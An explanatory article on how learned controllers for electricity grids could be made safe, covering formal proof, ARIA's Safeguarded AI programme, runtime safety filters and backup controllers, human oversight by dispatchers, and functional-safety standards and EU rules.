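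A fault tree, a common form of risk model, traces a dangerous event back to the combinations of faults that could cause it. Suppose a plant needs its backup power about once a year and has two generators, each of which fails to start once in 100 attempts. If these failures are independent, both generators fail once in 10,000 attempts, so the annual probability of losing backup power is about 1 in 10,000. This deduction is valid given its inputs, and Dalrymple and colleagues describe fault trees as deduction in probabilistic logic. But the 1 in 100 comes from maintenance records, and independence is an assumption. If a flood that cuts the main supply and ruins both generators happens once in 1,000 years, the annual probability rises to about 11 in 10,000.

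This calculation works poorly for learned controllers. Two copies of the same network give the same wrong answer to the same input, so a second copy adds almost no protection. A network also does not wear out at a steady rate that engineers could look up in a table.

A proof can replace part of the calculation. If it shows that the controller never breaks the specification in the model, what remains is the chance that the model is wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for this. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε in each step, the specification holds over n steps in the real world with probability at least

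(1 − ε)ⁿ.

A controller that acts every five minutes takes 105,120 steps a year. With ε at one in a million, the formula gives an upper bound of about 10% on the annual probability of failure. Lowering that bound to 1 in 10,000 requires an ε of about one in a billion, or one modelling error in roughly 10,000 years, which nobody could confirm by watching the grid. These are upper bounds because many modelling errors would do no harm and a monitor would catch some of the others. Even so, an annual failure rate for a proved controller would depend heavily on evidence about the model.

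Aviation is a different kind of precedent. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes DO-178, the certification standard for aircraft software, as process-based. The standard deals mainly with how developers plan, review and test their code, and they can meet it without calculating a failure rate for the software. Some aircraft developers use formal methods, but DO-178 does not require a proof of safety. The comparison supports Dalrymple's call for strict thresholds and explicit assumptions better than it supports the claim that proofs made those industries safe.

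### What proof has achieved in software

The best practical evidence for formal proof comes from conventional software. HACMS was a DARPA programme (DARPA is the US military's research agency) to build vehicle software that remote attackers could not take over. At the start, professional hackers with six weeks of access and the full source code found serious weaknesses in every vehicle. They could take control of a small quadcopter in flight and crash its operator's computer.

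Researchers then rewrote most of the quadcopter's software, about 80,000 of 100,000 lines according to DARPA's *HACMS* case study. They proved that the new code handled memory safely and that the aircraft would discard any malformed or unauthenticated message. The hackers had another six weeks and failed to break in.

A harder test followed on the quadcopter and a Boeing helicopter. The mission computer ran seL4, a small operating-system core whose developers had proved that its code meets its specification. seL4 divided the computer into separate partitions. The researchers gave the hackers full control of the partition that ran the camera software and challenged them to break out of it. In six weeks, the hackers destroyed the camera software but could not affect the flight. DARPA later repeated the attack on the helicopter in the air with two test pilots aboard, and it failed again.

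These results come from the people who ran the programme, though DARPA adds that hackers at later public events also failed to break the system. Fisher and colleagues state that the results depend on the attackers having no physical access and the hardware working correctly. Attackers could still jam the radio link. The evidence that the proofs worked came from tests.

An independent test of CompCert, a compiler with a correctness proof, shows more precisely where proofs can fail. A compiler turns source code into machine instructions. In 2011, the programming-language researcher John Regehr reported 325 bugs that random test programs exposed in various C compilers. The few in CompCert were in a part the proof did not yet cover and in the model of the hardware. After about six years of processor time, the tests had found no bug in the part the developers had proved correct.

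None of this proves that a learned controller is safe. A program that runs a neural network is short and mostly multiplies and adds numbers, so proving it correct is comparatively easy. A grid operator could also use seL4 to stop hackers from changing the controller's weights. But if the weights lead the controller to discharge the battery at the wrong time, the verified software will still discharge it then.

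### The UK programme and its turn away from the grid

Safeguarded AI, the £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), set out to produce the missing demonstration. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the programme's original thesis, listed electricity balancing among the possible early uses. One part of the programme was to train a controller for an important complex system, at least in simulation. The controller was to have verifiable bounds on its probability of failure and outperform uncertified alternatives. Another part was to end with an organisation keeping such a controller in production use.

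The applications work began with a preparatory phase that had a budget of £5.4 million and around ten teams, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* notice. One project, SAGEflex at the University of Oxford, deals directly with power grids. It uses multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which many learned controllers act together, to coordinate electric vehicles, heat pumps and batteries. In the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI*, project leader Thomas Morstyn names the lack of rigorous safeguards as the main barrier to industry adoption. The team planned to write safety specifications, create a graded set of test problems, and build a software platform connecting to ARIA's verification tools.

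PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex* page lists two key outputs, both from 2026. One is GradMAP, a learning method that coordinates large numbers of devices while accounting for network limits and uncertainty. The other uses reinforcement learning to cap the power of processors in AI data centres so that they can help stabilise the grid's frequency. The lab mentions no proof or certificate for either in its summaries.

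By then ARIA had changed the programme. It had planned to give one organisation an £18 million grant for the machine-learning work, with applications due on 1 October 2025, but it cancelled the award in November. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models had improved faster than expected and would probably soon have many of the abilities the money was meant to develop. Dalrymple also thought ARIA would more likely than not have chosen no team.

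In 2026 the agency also dropped a planned funding call for applications in physical systems, which mattered more directly to grids. An update on ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page says that existing projects will run to their scheduled end and that a few may get extensions. It says the programme moved to cybersecurity because AI has made the need more urgent there and because developers have openly released powerful models that the programme had hoped they might hold back. Dalrymple became technical adviser, and Nora Ammann took over as director.

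Ammann's revised thesis of May 2026, in *Safeguarded AI*, moves the £18 million into open-source tools for writing and checking proofs. Ammann also writes that international agreement to release powerful AI only through verified safeguards has become less likely. Energy dispatch and transmission planning remain possible applications for when the tools are more mature. The programme ends in late 2027, and Ammann leaves open whether there will be another applications call before then.

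Power grids may still benefit indirectly. Dalrymple's leading idea in November 2025 was a formally verified firewall for critical infrastructure, where connections that once ran over dedicated wires now use the internet. The firewall would protect a grid controller from intruders but would not guarantee anything about the controller's decisions.

ARIA's stated reasons concern urgency and AI progress, and it has not reported that proof failed on a grid problem. But success is also easier in cybersecurity. ARIA's call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), argues that defenders can in principle describe every way attackers could reach a piece of code through a network. Nobody can describe every combination of weather, equipment faults and human behaviour on a grid. Success in cybersecurity would show that large proofs have become practical, but a grid demonstration would also need a good model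 of the grid.

### How cheap AI can make proof

Proof has been expensive. Designing and writing the seL4 microkernel took two person-years, and proving its 10,000 lines of code correct took another 11, according to Fisher and colleagues. The proof has about 480,000 lines. The team spent nine more person-years on methods and tools, for a total of 22. ARIA puts the total at about 27, which suggests that it counts the supporting work differently. Few grid companies would pay for either amount of work on each version of a controller.

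ARIA expects AI to reduce the work of writing proofs, because writing a proof is largely a search through possible steps and a small checker can reject every wrong attempt. Its call cites a 2025 benchmark in which AI models received 12,504 formal specifications across three languages and had to write programs along with proofs that the programs met them. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, where a built-in solver does much of the proving, but on only 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. AI has advanced quickly since then, so these rates are better read as a minimum for current models.

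The benchmark measures the part of the work that suits AI best, because the specifications were already written and the models could choose programs that were easy to prove correct. For seL4, specifying correct behaviour was itself a long task. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, human effort will shift to auditing specifications and assumptions. For a grid controller, AI may reduce the work of that audit much less than the work of the proof, because the audit requires engineers who know the grid.

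Engineers also cannot freely rewrite a trained network to make a proof easier. One lesson from HACMS was to develop the code and its proof together, because verifying finished code is harder. The equivalent for a neural network would be to train it from the start to be easy to verify. The cancelled £18 million was partly meant to pay for developing such training. Ammann concedes that directly proving that a neural network keeps a power grid stable may not be tractable, and hopes that AI can instead learn compact certificates that are easy to check.

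ARIA's £20 million cybersecurity call gives an idea of the savings it is aiming for. It describes teams of two to four people who would build and verify a component in six weeks, with an average of up to £200,000 of computing per cycle. Four people working for six weeks is less than half a person-year. Some of these components may be much smaller than seL4, so the figures are not directly comparable. They are also only plans. ARIA has yet to announce the successful teams, according to its *Safeguarded AI* funding page, so the call has produced no results on cost.

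Easier proof search also creates a new risk, because an AI system that tries millions of proofs will eventually exploit any bug that makes the checker accept a false one. ARIA therefore includes proof checkers among the software it wants teams to verify.

The cost argument for proof is strongest when verification is repeated. Dalrymple and colleagues expect that once engineers have a good specification and working tools, verifying each new AI system will cost much less than verifying the first. If an operator retrains the battery controller, it can rerun the verifier on the new weights with the same voltage floor, whereas it would have to start a new operating record. The saving lasts only while the model of the line remains valid. When a new data centre or solar farm connects, engineers have to revise the model and audit it again before they can rely on another proof.

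## The case for limiting the controller's actions while it runs

Proving a neural network safe means reasoning about all its weights, and every retraining changes them. Some engineers would instead leave the network unproven and have a much smaller program, the safety filter, replace any action that could break a limit. They would then have to verify only the filter, which stays the same after retraining. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this as separating "capability" from "authority".

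Grids already work partly this way. The voltage regulator on a large generator can raise the rotor current to support the grid, but a separate limiter cuts the current back before the rotor overheats, regardless of why the regulator raised it.

Engineers can also change a filter's limits without retraining anything. *PowerZooJax* (2026), a benchmark for learned grid controllers, shows what can happen without a filter. In ordinary tests, every voltage controller had few or no violations, and so did a baseline with no control. When *PowerZooJax* narrowed the permitted voltage band and kept the controllers' decisions the same, the best learned controllers broke the new limits in an average of 4.9 of the 48 steps in an episode, compared with 8.7 for no control. A variant trained with an explicit constraint on violations averaged 7.9. A filter could have applied the new band as soon as engineers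 entered it, though it would still have needed enough influence over the voltage to keep it within the band.

### A backup controller that can take over

The Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s, has a main controller, a backup controller and a monitor. The main controller can be anything that performs well, such as a neural network. The backup may perform worse but is simple enough to verify. At each step, the monitor reads the system's state and computes where the main controller's action could lead. If the backup could still keep the system safe from there, the monitor allows the action. Otherwise it gives control to the backup. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares this to a driving instructor's car, which has two steering wheels and two sets of brakes.

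The paper calls the switching logic the key challenge, because the monitor has to act while the backup can still prevent a violation. Suppose a transformer must stay below 110°C, its temperature can rise by at most 2 degrees a minute, and the backup needs five minutes to reduce the load enough to stop the rise. The monitor then has to switch to the backup by 100°C. If it checks only once a minute, the temperature can rise another 2 degrees between checks, so the threshold has to be 98°C, which keeps the main controller from using the top 12 degrees.

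Many quantities on a grid change together, so engineers have to calculate a safe region instead of a single threshold. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) automates this calculation for a simulated microgrid, a small local grid, with a neural controller. The safety limits held even when an attacker altered the controller's inputs. The monitor switched away from the neural controller only shortly before a violation would have become unavoidable, so it left the controller mostly unrestricted.

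According to Phan, Grosu and colleagues in *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019), the backup in the traditional design stays in control permanently after a switch. A single bad proposal would then end the use of the learned controller. Their version can return control to the learned controller and retrains it after an unsafe proposal. The condition for returning control has to be stricter than the condition for switching to the backup. If the transformer's monitor returned control at 97.9°C, the two controllers might alternate every few minutes. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the monitor switches back only when the system is both safe and stable.

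Verifying the backup can also be difficult, since a good backup for a grid may be complicated. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) replace the advance proof with a check at every step. Before allowing an action, the program calculates what the backup would do afterwards. If that whole sequence is safe, the program stores it and allows the action. If not, the system follows the last stored sequence, which has already passed the check. They prove that this arrangement is safe and demonstrate it on simulated groups of F-16 aircraft whose neural controllers sometimes issued unsafe commands. This method requires more computing at every step, and the model has to be accurate for the whole length of the stored sequence.

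### A table of permitted actions

A shield is a filter that a computer builds in advance from a finite model. Engineers divide the system's condition into a limited number of states, then list the actions available in each state and every state that each action could lead to. They also specify what must never happen. The computer first deletes the states that violate this specification. It then deletes any state in which every action could lead to a deleted state, and repeats this step until there are no more states to delete. In each remaining state, the shield permits only actions that cannot lead to a deleted state.

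For example, engineers could sort a line's loading into four bands: below 80% of its rating, 80 to 90%, 90 to 100%, and overloaded. The controller can raise the loading by one band, hold it or lower it by one, after which a disturbance may push it up by one more. Suppose the controller cannot lower the loading once it is above 90%, because the generator that relieves the line has no room left to adjust. The computer deletes the overloaded band, and then the 90 to 100% band, because holding there could end in an overload. At 80 to 90%, the shield permits only lowering. Below 80%, it permits holding or lowering. A filter that checked only one step ahead would allow the controller to hold at 85%, since the next state would still be within the rating, but a disturbance could then push the loading above 90%, where the controller can no longer rule out an overload.

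*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), which introduced the method for learned controllers, reports that controllers with a shield performed at least as well as those without one in all its experiments. The main downside it identifies is that the method needs a model of which actions are unsafe. Grids also have a size problem. The 2026 competition grid described earlier has 186 lines, and four bands for each would give about 10¹¹² states, so a complete table is realistic only for a small part of a grid or a very coarse description of a large one.

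*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* uses a looser shield that needs no table. The shield simulates each proposed action one step ahead. If any line would exceed 98% of its rating, it blocks the action and the controller does nothing for that step. In tests on a 14-bus grid with a forced line outage, a learned controller lasted an average of 50 of 200 steps without the shield and 158 with it. But the highest line loading still averaged 114% of the rating with the shield, probably because the shield never checks whether doing nothing is safe, and doing nothing is often unsafe after an outage.

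A second learned controller, which chose from a small set of switching actions, completed all 200 steps with an average peak loading of 85%. The shield blocked only one of its actions per four runs, so most of the improvement came from the controller. On the large test grid, an unshielded learned controller also completed every run, with almost the same peak loading as the shielded one. All of this evidence is weak, because the outage tests covered only 20 runs and the text still contains a note to replace the figures.

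### A margin that may shrink but not run out

Control barrier functions suit quantities that vary continuously, such as flow, voltage and frequency. Engineers choose a function h that is positive in safe states, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. For a line with a limit of 400 megawatts (MW), h can simply be 400 minus the flow. The filter allows an action only if

h(next state) ≥ (1 − γ) · h(state),

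where γ is a fixed number above 0 and no greater than 1. The margin can therefore shrink by at most a fraction γ in each step. If γ is 0.5, a margin of 20 MW can fall to 10, then 5, then 2.5, but it cannot become negative. *Predictive Control Barrier Functions for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Unmodeled Delays* (2025) gives the short general proof. After k steps, the margin is at least (1 − γ)ᵏ times its starting value, which is never below zero if the system starts within its limit. When γ is 1, the condition requires only that the next state be within the limit.

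If the controller's action meets the condition, the filter does not change it. Otherwise, the filter replaces it with the nearest action that meets the condition. *Computing Safe Control Inputs using Discrete-Time Matrix Control Barrier Functions* (2025) formulates this selection as a small optimisation problem.

Suppose the line carries 380 MW. The controller can shift generation, and half of each shift appears on the line:

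next flow = present flow + ½ × action + disturbance.

The disturbance can be up to 10 MW in either direction. The controller requests +60, which in the worst case would bring the next flow to 380 + 30 + 10 = 420 MW, over the 400 MW limit. With γ at 1, the filter allows only actions that keep 380 + ½ × action + 10 at or below 400, so it replaces +60 with +20, the largest action that meets this condition.

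A smaller γ makes the filter stricter. At γ = 0.5, the 20 MW margin may fall only to 10 MW, so the next flow can be at most 390 MW and the largest permitted action is zero. At γ = 0.25, the filter would require a reduction of at least 10 MW even though the line is well within its limit. Small values slow the approach to the limit, which leaves more time to correct errors but also leaves more of the line's capacity unused.

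### Whether a safe action always exists

The condition is useful only if, in every safe state, at least one available action meets it. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes this requirement in the definition of a barrier function. In the example, the hardest case is a line already at its limit. The action must then satisfy 400 + ½ × action + 10 ≤ 400, so it has to be −20 or lower. If the controller can go down to −40, any action from −40 to −20 is safe. An action of −20 also works below the limit, because it cancels the largest possible disturbance and keeps the margin from shrinking. A safe action therefore exists at every step, as long as the controller has this range and disturbances stay within 10 MW.

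Suppose an outage disconnects some of the generators, and the controller can go down only to −10. At the limit, even that action allows a worst-case next flow of 400 − 5 + 10 = 405 MW. Starting with a larger margin only delays the problem. If the worst disturbance keeps recurring, the flow rises by 5 MW per step even with the controller at −10, so from 380 MW it reaches the limit after four steps and exceeds it on the fifth. Before any outage, engineers therefore have to hold enough generation in reserve that an action of −20 remains possible after any single loss.

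A filter can also measure how close it is to having no allowable action. *Robust Safety Filtering for Input-Constrained Underactuated Linear Systems* (2026) compares the lowest and highest actions that the equipment and safety limits allow. At the limit in the example, these are −40 MW and −20 MW, which leaves 20 MW of room. After the outage, the equipment allows nothing below −10 MW and safety allows nothing above −20 MW, so no action satisfies both. An alarm that sounded whenever the room fell below, say, 5 MW would give operators some warning.

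Limits can also conflict. If a neighbouring line would overload at any action below −15, no action is safe for both lines, even though each has safe actions of its own. A filter for a whole grid therefore has to check all the limits together.

### Barrier filters on simulated grids

*Power System CBFs* (Albustami, Taha and Johnson, 2026) tested a barrier filter that adjusts the settings of generators' conventional controls. The tests used two standard grids, one with four generators and one with ten. When load rose suddenly on the smaller grid, the filter kept all four generators' voltages and frequencies within their limits. Without it, the voltage left the permitted band.

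In harder cases, the filter did not have enough control to keep the grid within its limits. When every load on the larger grid rose by 15% in one second, the barrier values in the paper correspond to a lowest voltage of about 0.84 pu without the filter and 0.92 pu with it, both below the limit of 0.95 pu. When the loads rose by 20%, the unfiltered simulation collapsed after 2.6 seconds, while the filtered one ran to the end with its voltage briefly too low. When the smaller grid lost a generator, the filter reduced the largest frequency deviation from about 0.66 to 0.62 hertz, still above the limit of 0.5 hertz.

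In these cases, no permitted action met the barrier condition, so the filter searched for the action that violated it least. This clearly helped, but the safety theorem no longer applied. Albustami and colleagues could certify safety in advance only for mild disturbances, such as a 2% rise in load with forecast errors of about 1%.

The filter had 20 milliseconds for each step. It took 7 milliseconds on average and 38 at its slowest in the 15% case, and 15 on average and 87 at its slowest in the 20% case. The delays came during the most difficult part of the disturbance, when a late correction is most harmful. Most of the time went on calculating how the grid would respond, while choosing the action usually took well under a millisecond. The calculation also needs a one-time preparation, which took minutes for the ten-generator grid and did not finish in any practical time for a grid with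 140 buses.

A filter that uses only local measurements avoids much of this work. In *Decentralized Control Barrier Function Filters for Frequency Containment With Inverters*, Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese (2026) designed one for inverters, the power electronics that connect solar farms and batteries to the grid. They tested it by adding 525 MW of load to a 39-bus grid in a detailed simulation. Without the filters, the frequency at several inverters fell below the limit they had set, 0.07 hertz under normal, but the filters kept it within that limit.

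Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese then gave the inverters realistic power limits. Two inverters could not supply as much power as their filters called for, and the frequency at one of them fell below the allowed minimum. Slow filters also failed. The frequency stayed within its limit when the filter's time constant, a measure of how slowly it responds, was no more than about 12 milliseconds. Above that, violations appeared and grew, and they began sooner in the detailed simulation than in the simplified model used for the design.

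Neither team put its filter around a neural network. The mathematics would still apply, because the barrier condition doesn't depend on the type of controller. But the test results may not apply, because a network trained to cut costs could operate close to the limits much more of the time than a conventional control does.

### Moving a network's output to a safe setting

Neural networks that approximate optimal power flow are easier to keep within limits, because a further calculation can correct their settings before anyone uses them. The usual method, projection, finds the nearest settings that satisfy every limit. But projection is itself an optimisation problem, and people use these networks to avoid slow optimisation.

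In *Real-Time Neural Distributed Energy Resources Dispatch with Feasibility Guarantees*, Zhu, Xu and Sun (2026) speed up the search for a safe setting by searching only along the straight line between the network's output and a setting known to be safe. Suppose the network proposes 10 MW from a solar farm, 4 MW is known to be safe, and the real limit is 8 MW. The program tries the midpoint, 7 MW, which passes. It then tries 8.5 MW, which fails, and 7.75 MW, which passes. After ten halvings, the last value that passed is within 0.01 MW of the limit, and the program can use it.

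They tested this on solar dispatch in local networks with 33 and 129 buses. The objective was to minimise line losses and wasted solar power. In each table cell, the first figure is for the smaller network.

| Method | Cases within all limits | Shortfall from the best solution | Average correction time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 47.7% / 8.8% | 0.08% / 0.43% | none |
| Network trained with penalties for violations | 87.2% / 69.4% | 1.71% / 3.19% | none |
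| Penalties and nearest-point projection | 100% / 100% | 1.89% / 3.37% | 89 / 159 milliseconds |
| Penalties and straight-line search | 100% / 100% | 1.95% / 3.72% | 3 / 7 milliseconds |

Penalties in training did not produce a controller that always stayed within the limits, and they worked less well on the larger network. Correcting the output removed every violation and reduced performance by only a further 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points. The plain network's tiny shortfall is misleading, because settings that break the limits can look better than any solution that stays within them.

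The guarantee depends on always having a safe setting to start from. Zhu and colleagues calculate a rule in advance that supplies one for any demand and solar output within a stated range. If demand goes outside that range, the rule may return an unsafe setting, and the search would then have no safe setting to move towards.

Projection has also worked on much larger grids. *A hard-constrained NN learning framework for rapidly restoring AC-OPF from DC-OPF* (2026) corrects a network's output with an embedded optimisation model and satisfied all the constraints on a grid with 9,241 buses. Barrier filters have worked only on far smaller grids, partly because projection deals only with steady settings and ignores how the grid moves between them. *GENCO* (2026), which describes a neural solver for grid calculations, notes that methods like projection are slower and more complicated than those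 that only encourage a network to respect the limits.

### Google's data-centre cooling

Google has used a learned system inside such limits since 2018. Before that, the system only recommended settings for fans and other cooling equipment, and staff decided whether to apply them. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) reported that its recommendations had cut the energy used for cooling by around 40%, and that the system now ran the cooling at several data centres itself. Google made the change for a reason similar to Swissgrid's, after staff told the developers that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort.

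*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes an AI system that controls data centre cooling. Every five minutes, neural networks in the cloud receive readings from thousands of sensors and predict how possible actions would affect energy use and temperature. The program discards low-confidence actions, checks the rest against limits set by the operators, and sends the best one to the data centre, where the local control system checks it against its own limits. If the plant still breaks a limit, control passes smoothly to a neutral state. Conventional rules remain available as a backup, and operators can switch to them at any time. The design combines a filter with a Simplex-style backup.

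Over nine months, the improvement over the plants' past energy efficiency rose from 12% to about 30%. Google kept the system within a narrow operating range, accepting smaller savings for safety. That choice may partly explain the difference between 40% and 30%, but the two figures may not use the same baseline.

This shows that an operator of critical equipment was willing to run a learned system behind independent checks. It is weaker evidence of how safe the arrangement was, because Gamble and Gao worked on the project and give no count of blocked actions or broken limits. It is also unclear whether the system counts as reinforcement learning. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) lists it as reinforcement learning, but *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not, because no public primary source establishes that it was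 more than prediction combined with optimisation.

The survey does count later trials at two commercial buildings. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo et al., 2022) reports savings of about 9% and 13% there and names keeping within constraints as one of the difficulties. According to the survey, this is difficult because a program can only predict whether a future sensor reading will stay within a limit. It can guarantee a limit on its own actions, such as a minimum water temperature setting, by never choosing anything beyond it. Similarly, a grid filter can guarantee that a battery never receives an order for more than 5 MW, but how reliably it can keep the flow on a line within a limit depends on how accurately it predicts that flow.

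### Where a filter can fail

Critics point out that the filter needs its own model of the grid. If 70% of each action reached the line in the example, instead of half, the permitted action of +20 could take the flow to 404 MW. Supporters reply that the filter's model needs to cover only the limits and can allow for its own errors. If engineers know only that between 30% and 70% of an action reaches the line, the filter can allow up to +14 at 380 MW, and at the line's limit it must require −33. That is within the controller's range, which extends to −40, but the margin is small.

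The filter also needs accurate measurements. If a faulty meter reads 380 MW when the flow is really 390, an action of +20 could raise the flow to 410. The filter should have its own meter where possible, because an error in a shared meter would affect both the filter and the learned controller. The standard theory for continuous systems assumes that the filter acts instantly, but *Practical Considerations for Discrete-Time Implementations of Continuous-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2024) points out that calculation and communication take time. Frequency filters also use the rate at which frequency is changing, and *Multi-time-scale Control of Power Systems* (2026) notes that directly calculating this rate amplifies measurement noise. Smoothing the noise adds delay, and the inverter filters of Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese began to fail once their time constant exceeded about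 12 milliseconds.

Choi, Tomlin and colleagues (2025) show in *When are safety filters safe?* that a barrier filter can enforce its own limit and still cause other quantities in the system to grow without bound. They give conditions that rule this out, and recommend that engineers check them for each filter and address stability at the same time.

The allowances for all these errors make the filter conservative. *Safety with Agency* (2025) explains that barrier filters generally protect a smaller region than the largest one that could be kept safe, so they block some harmless actions. In the example, a disturbance bound of 10 MW keeps the controller from ever aiming above 390 MW, which leaves 2.5% of the line's capacity unused. If engineers were less sure and set the bound at 30 MW, the filter would order a reduction of 20 MW at a flow of 380 MW, and the largest reduction it can order, 40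 MW, would no longer be enough at the limit. There is also no reason to have a learned controller if the filter constantly intervenes.

Training the controller with the filter in place can reduce the number of interventions. *A Human-AI Teaming Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Voltage Regulation* (2026) corrected actions during training whenever it predicted a voltage violation. The controller broke the limits much less often during training, though power losses were slightly higher. The paper cautions that these results alone do not establish that the learned controller would be safe acting autonomously.

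The hardest objection to answer is that limits can block the actions needed in an emergency. Suppose a line in the system's weakest corridor is heating up and at 99% of its rating. Two switching actions would bring it down to 85%, but the first would briefly raise it to 102%. A filter that looks one step ahead and enforces a limit of 100% would block the first action and so prevent the fix. Operators sometimes accept such an overload, because a line takes minutes to heat up and a blackout is worse.

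Engineers can give the filter a second set of limits for emergencies, such as the higher loading that a line can carry for ten minutes, or have it look several steps ahead. They can also let it choose the smallest violation when no safe action exists. Albustami and colleagues did this, and their filter prevented a voltage collapse. These measures cover only emergencies that somebody anticipated. In other emergencies, a person may need the authority to override the filter, and enough time and information to judge whether it is wrong.

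## The case for leaving final decisions to people and conventional controls

Many grid operators would leave final decisions to people from the start. A learned system would forecast, warn and recommend, and a trained dispatcher would decide. Some operators would also let the system act by itself, but only where an existing relay, governor or limiter can overrule it.

### Why operators prefer an adviser

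The other approaches have delivered little for grids so far. Learned agents still cause blackouts in large simulated grids, ARIA dropped its planned funding for applications in physical systems, and Albustami and colleagues could certify their barrier filter in advance only for mild disturbances. Operators who want AI only to advise them can still believe that learned control may one day be safe. They need only think that nobody has shown this yet and that finding out on a live grid isn't worth the risk of a regional blackout.

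PJM's account of its own trials, *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), describes enormous potential that "will not be fully realized overnight". ERCOT presents machine learning in real-time operation as decision support that gives operators recommendations at critical moments so they can decide faster.

Nine government agencies from seven countries are similarly cautious in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Operational technology means the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. The agencies warn that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical industrial decisions independently, and that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, "almost certainly should not be used to make safety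 decisions". RAND, an American research institute, also concludes that AI on the grid needs active and capable human oversight. Its researchers worry that AI could make harmful decisions that nobody can explain or fix, and act erratically in emergencies that its training data barely covered.

Someone also has to be accountable for the result. An American grid company that breaks a mandatory reliability standard risks a fine of more than $1 million a day for each violation, even if its software caused the violation. The nine agencies write that "ultimately, humans are responsible for functional safety". A dispatcher can reasonably accept that responsibility only if they have the power to refuse an action and enough information to judge it.

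The last argument is that operators can get much of the benefit without giving up control. Faster hydropower planning in Sichuan and better substation schedules at TenneT both came from tools that leave the decision to people. But the evidence is mixed. RAND modelled a very cold week in Europe and found that AI that automatically adjusts heating and cooling in commercial and industrial buildings more than doubled energy reserves and cut average costs by around 10%. Automatic control of wind turbines saved almost nothing. The larger gain came from automatic control, but of buildings rather than the grid itself. A fault in one building would not threaten a region, but thousands of buildings running the same program could shift a lot of demand at once.

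### What functional safety standards allow

Engineers who build protective systems usually work to IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic equipment that performs safety functions, or to an industry standard based on it. A safety function brings equipment to a safe state or keeps it there, for example by stopping a turbine before it spins too fast.

IEC 61508 defines four safety integrity levels, each with a range of permitted failure rates. For a function that works continuously, the lowest level allows less than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours (about 11 years), and the highest less than one in 100 million hours (about 11,400 years). For a function that acts only occasionally, the limits run from one failure in 10 calls to one in 10,000. Engineers can calculate how often hardware will fail at random, but software does not wear out, so the standard instead prescribes methods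 for developing and testing it, which become stricter at higher levels. The methods it recommends at the upper levels include formal proof.

The current edition dates from 2010, and its software rules are meant for programs that engineers write, not for ones that learn from data. ISO and IEC published a technical report on the problem in 2024, which the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reproduces in full. The report sorts AI software into three classes. Existing safety standards are enough for class I. Class II needs additional methods to fill the gaps. For class III, nobody yet knows a set of methods that would reduce the risk sufficiently. Deep neural networks are likely to fall into class II or III, even when the code library that runs them is in class I.

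The report also explains why ordinary testing works less well on neural networks. The structure of conventional code roughly matches the problem, so testers can check each part against the danger it deals with. Engineers also give each danger its own safeguard and test the safeguards separately. In a neural network, training data added to deal with one danger can change how the network handles another. The report recommends adding a non-AI backup that can take over, or a non-AI supervisor that keeps the network's actions within limits. It sets no failure rate, so developers have to derive one from the target for the whole system and choose the amount of test data accordingly.

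Another scale in the report describes how close the AI is to the safety function. If engineers separate the two so that the AI cannot affect the safety function, they can use existing methods whatever the AI's class. This supports letting a learned controller act under conventional protection. But a controller that dispatches power is rarely that separate, because it affects how often the protection has to act.

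Suppose a relay fails to act once in every 1,000 overloads. If a conventional controller overloads the line once a year, the relay will miss an overload about once in 1,000 years. A learned controller that saved money by running the line closer to its limit might overload it 20 times a year, and the same relay would then miss an overload about once every 50 years. Relays also protect equipment rather than customers' power supply, so a series of correct disconnections can black out a region.

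A third edition of IEC 61508 will deal with AI directly. According to BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, the draft covers class I software, and class II software in combination with a new specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, but class III software is not listed as covered. Voting closed on 13 November 2026, according to IEC's record of the same title (2026), and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. ISO/IEC TS 22440 will include requirements for non-AI functions that keep an AI system safe, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* project page. Its worked examples were still a committee draft in April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. An engineer who wants to certify a class II network will soon have a recognised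 route, but for now must work largely from drafts.

### The European Union's line between advice and safety

The EU's AI Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it serves as a safety component in running critical infrastructure, including the electricity supply. The duties for such systems were due to start in August 2026. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that have their own EU safety laws.

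From then on, developers will have to test a high-risk system against measures and thresholds that they chose beforehand. They will also have to design it so that people can override or stop it, and help those people stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The Act mentions backup plans as one way to make a system robust. It does not require a proof or set a failure rate.

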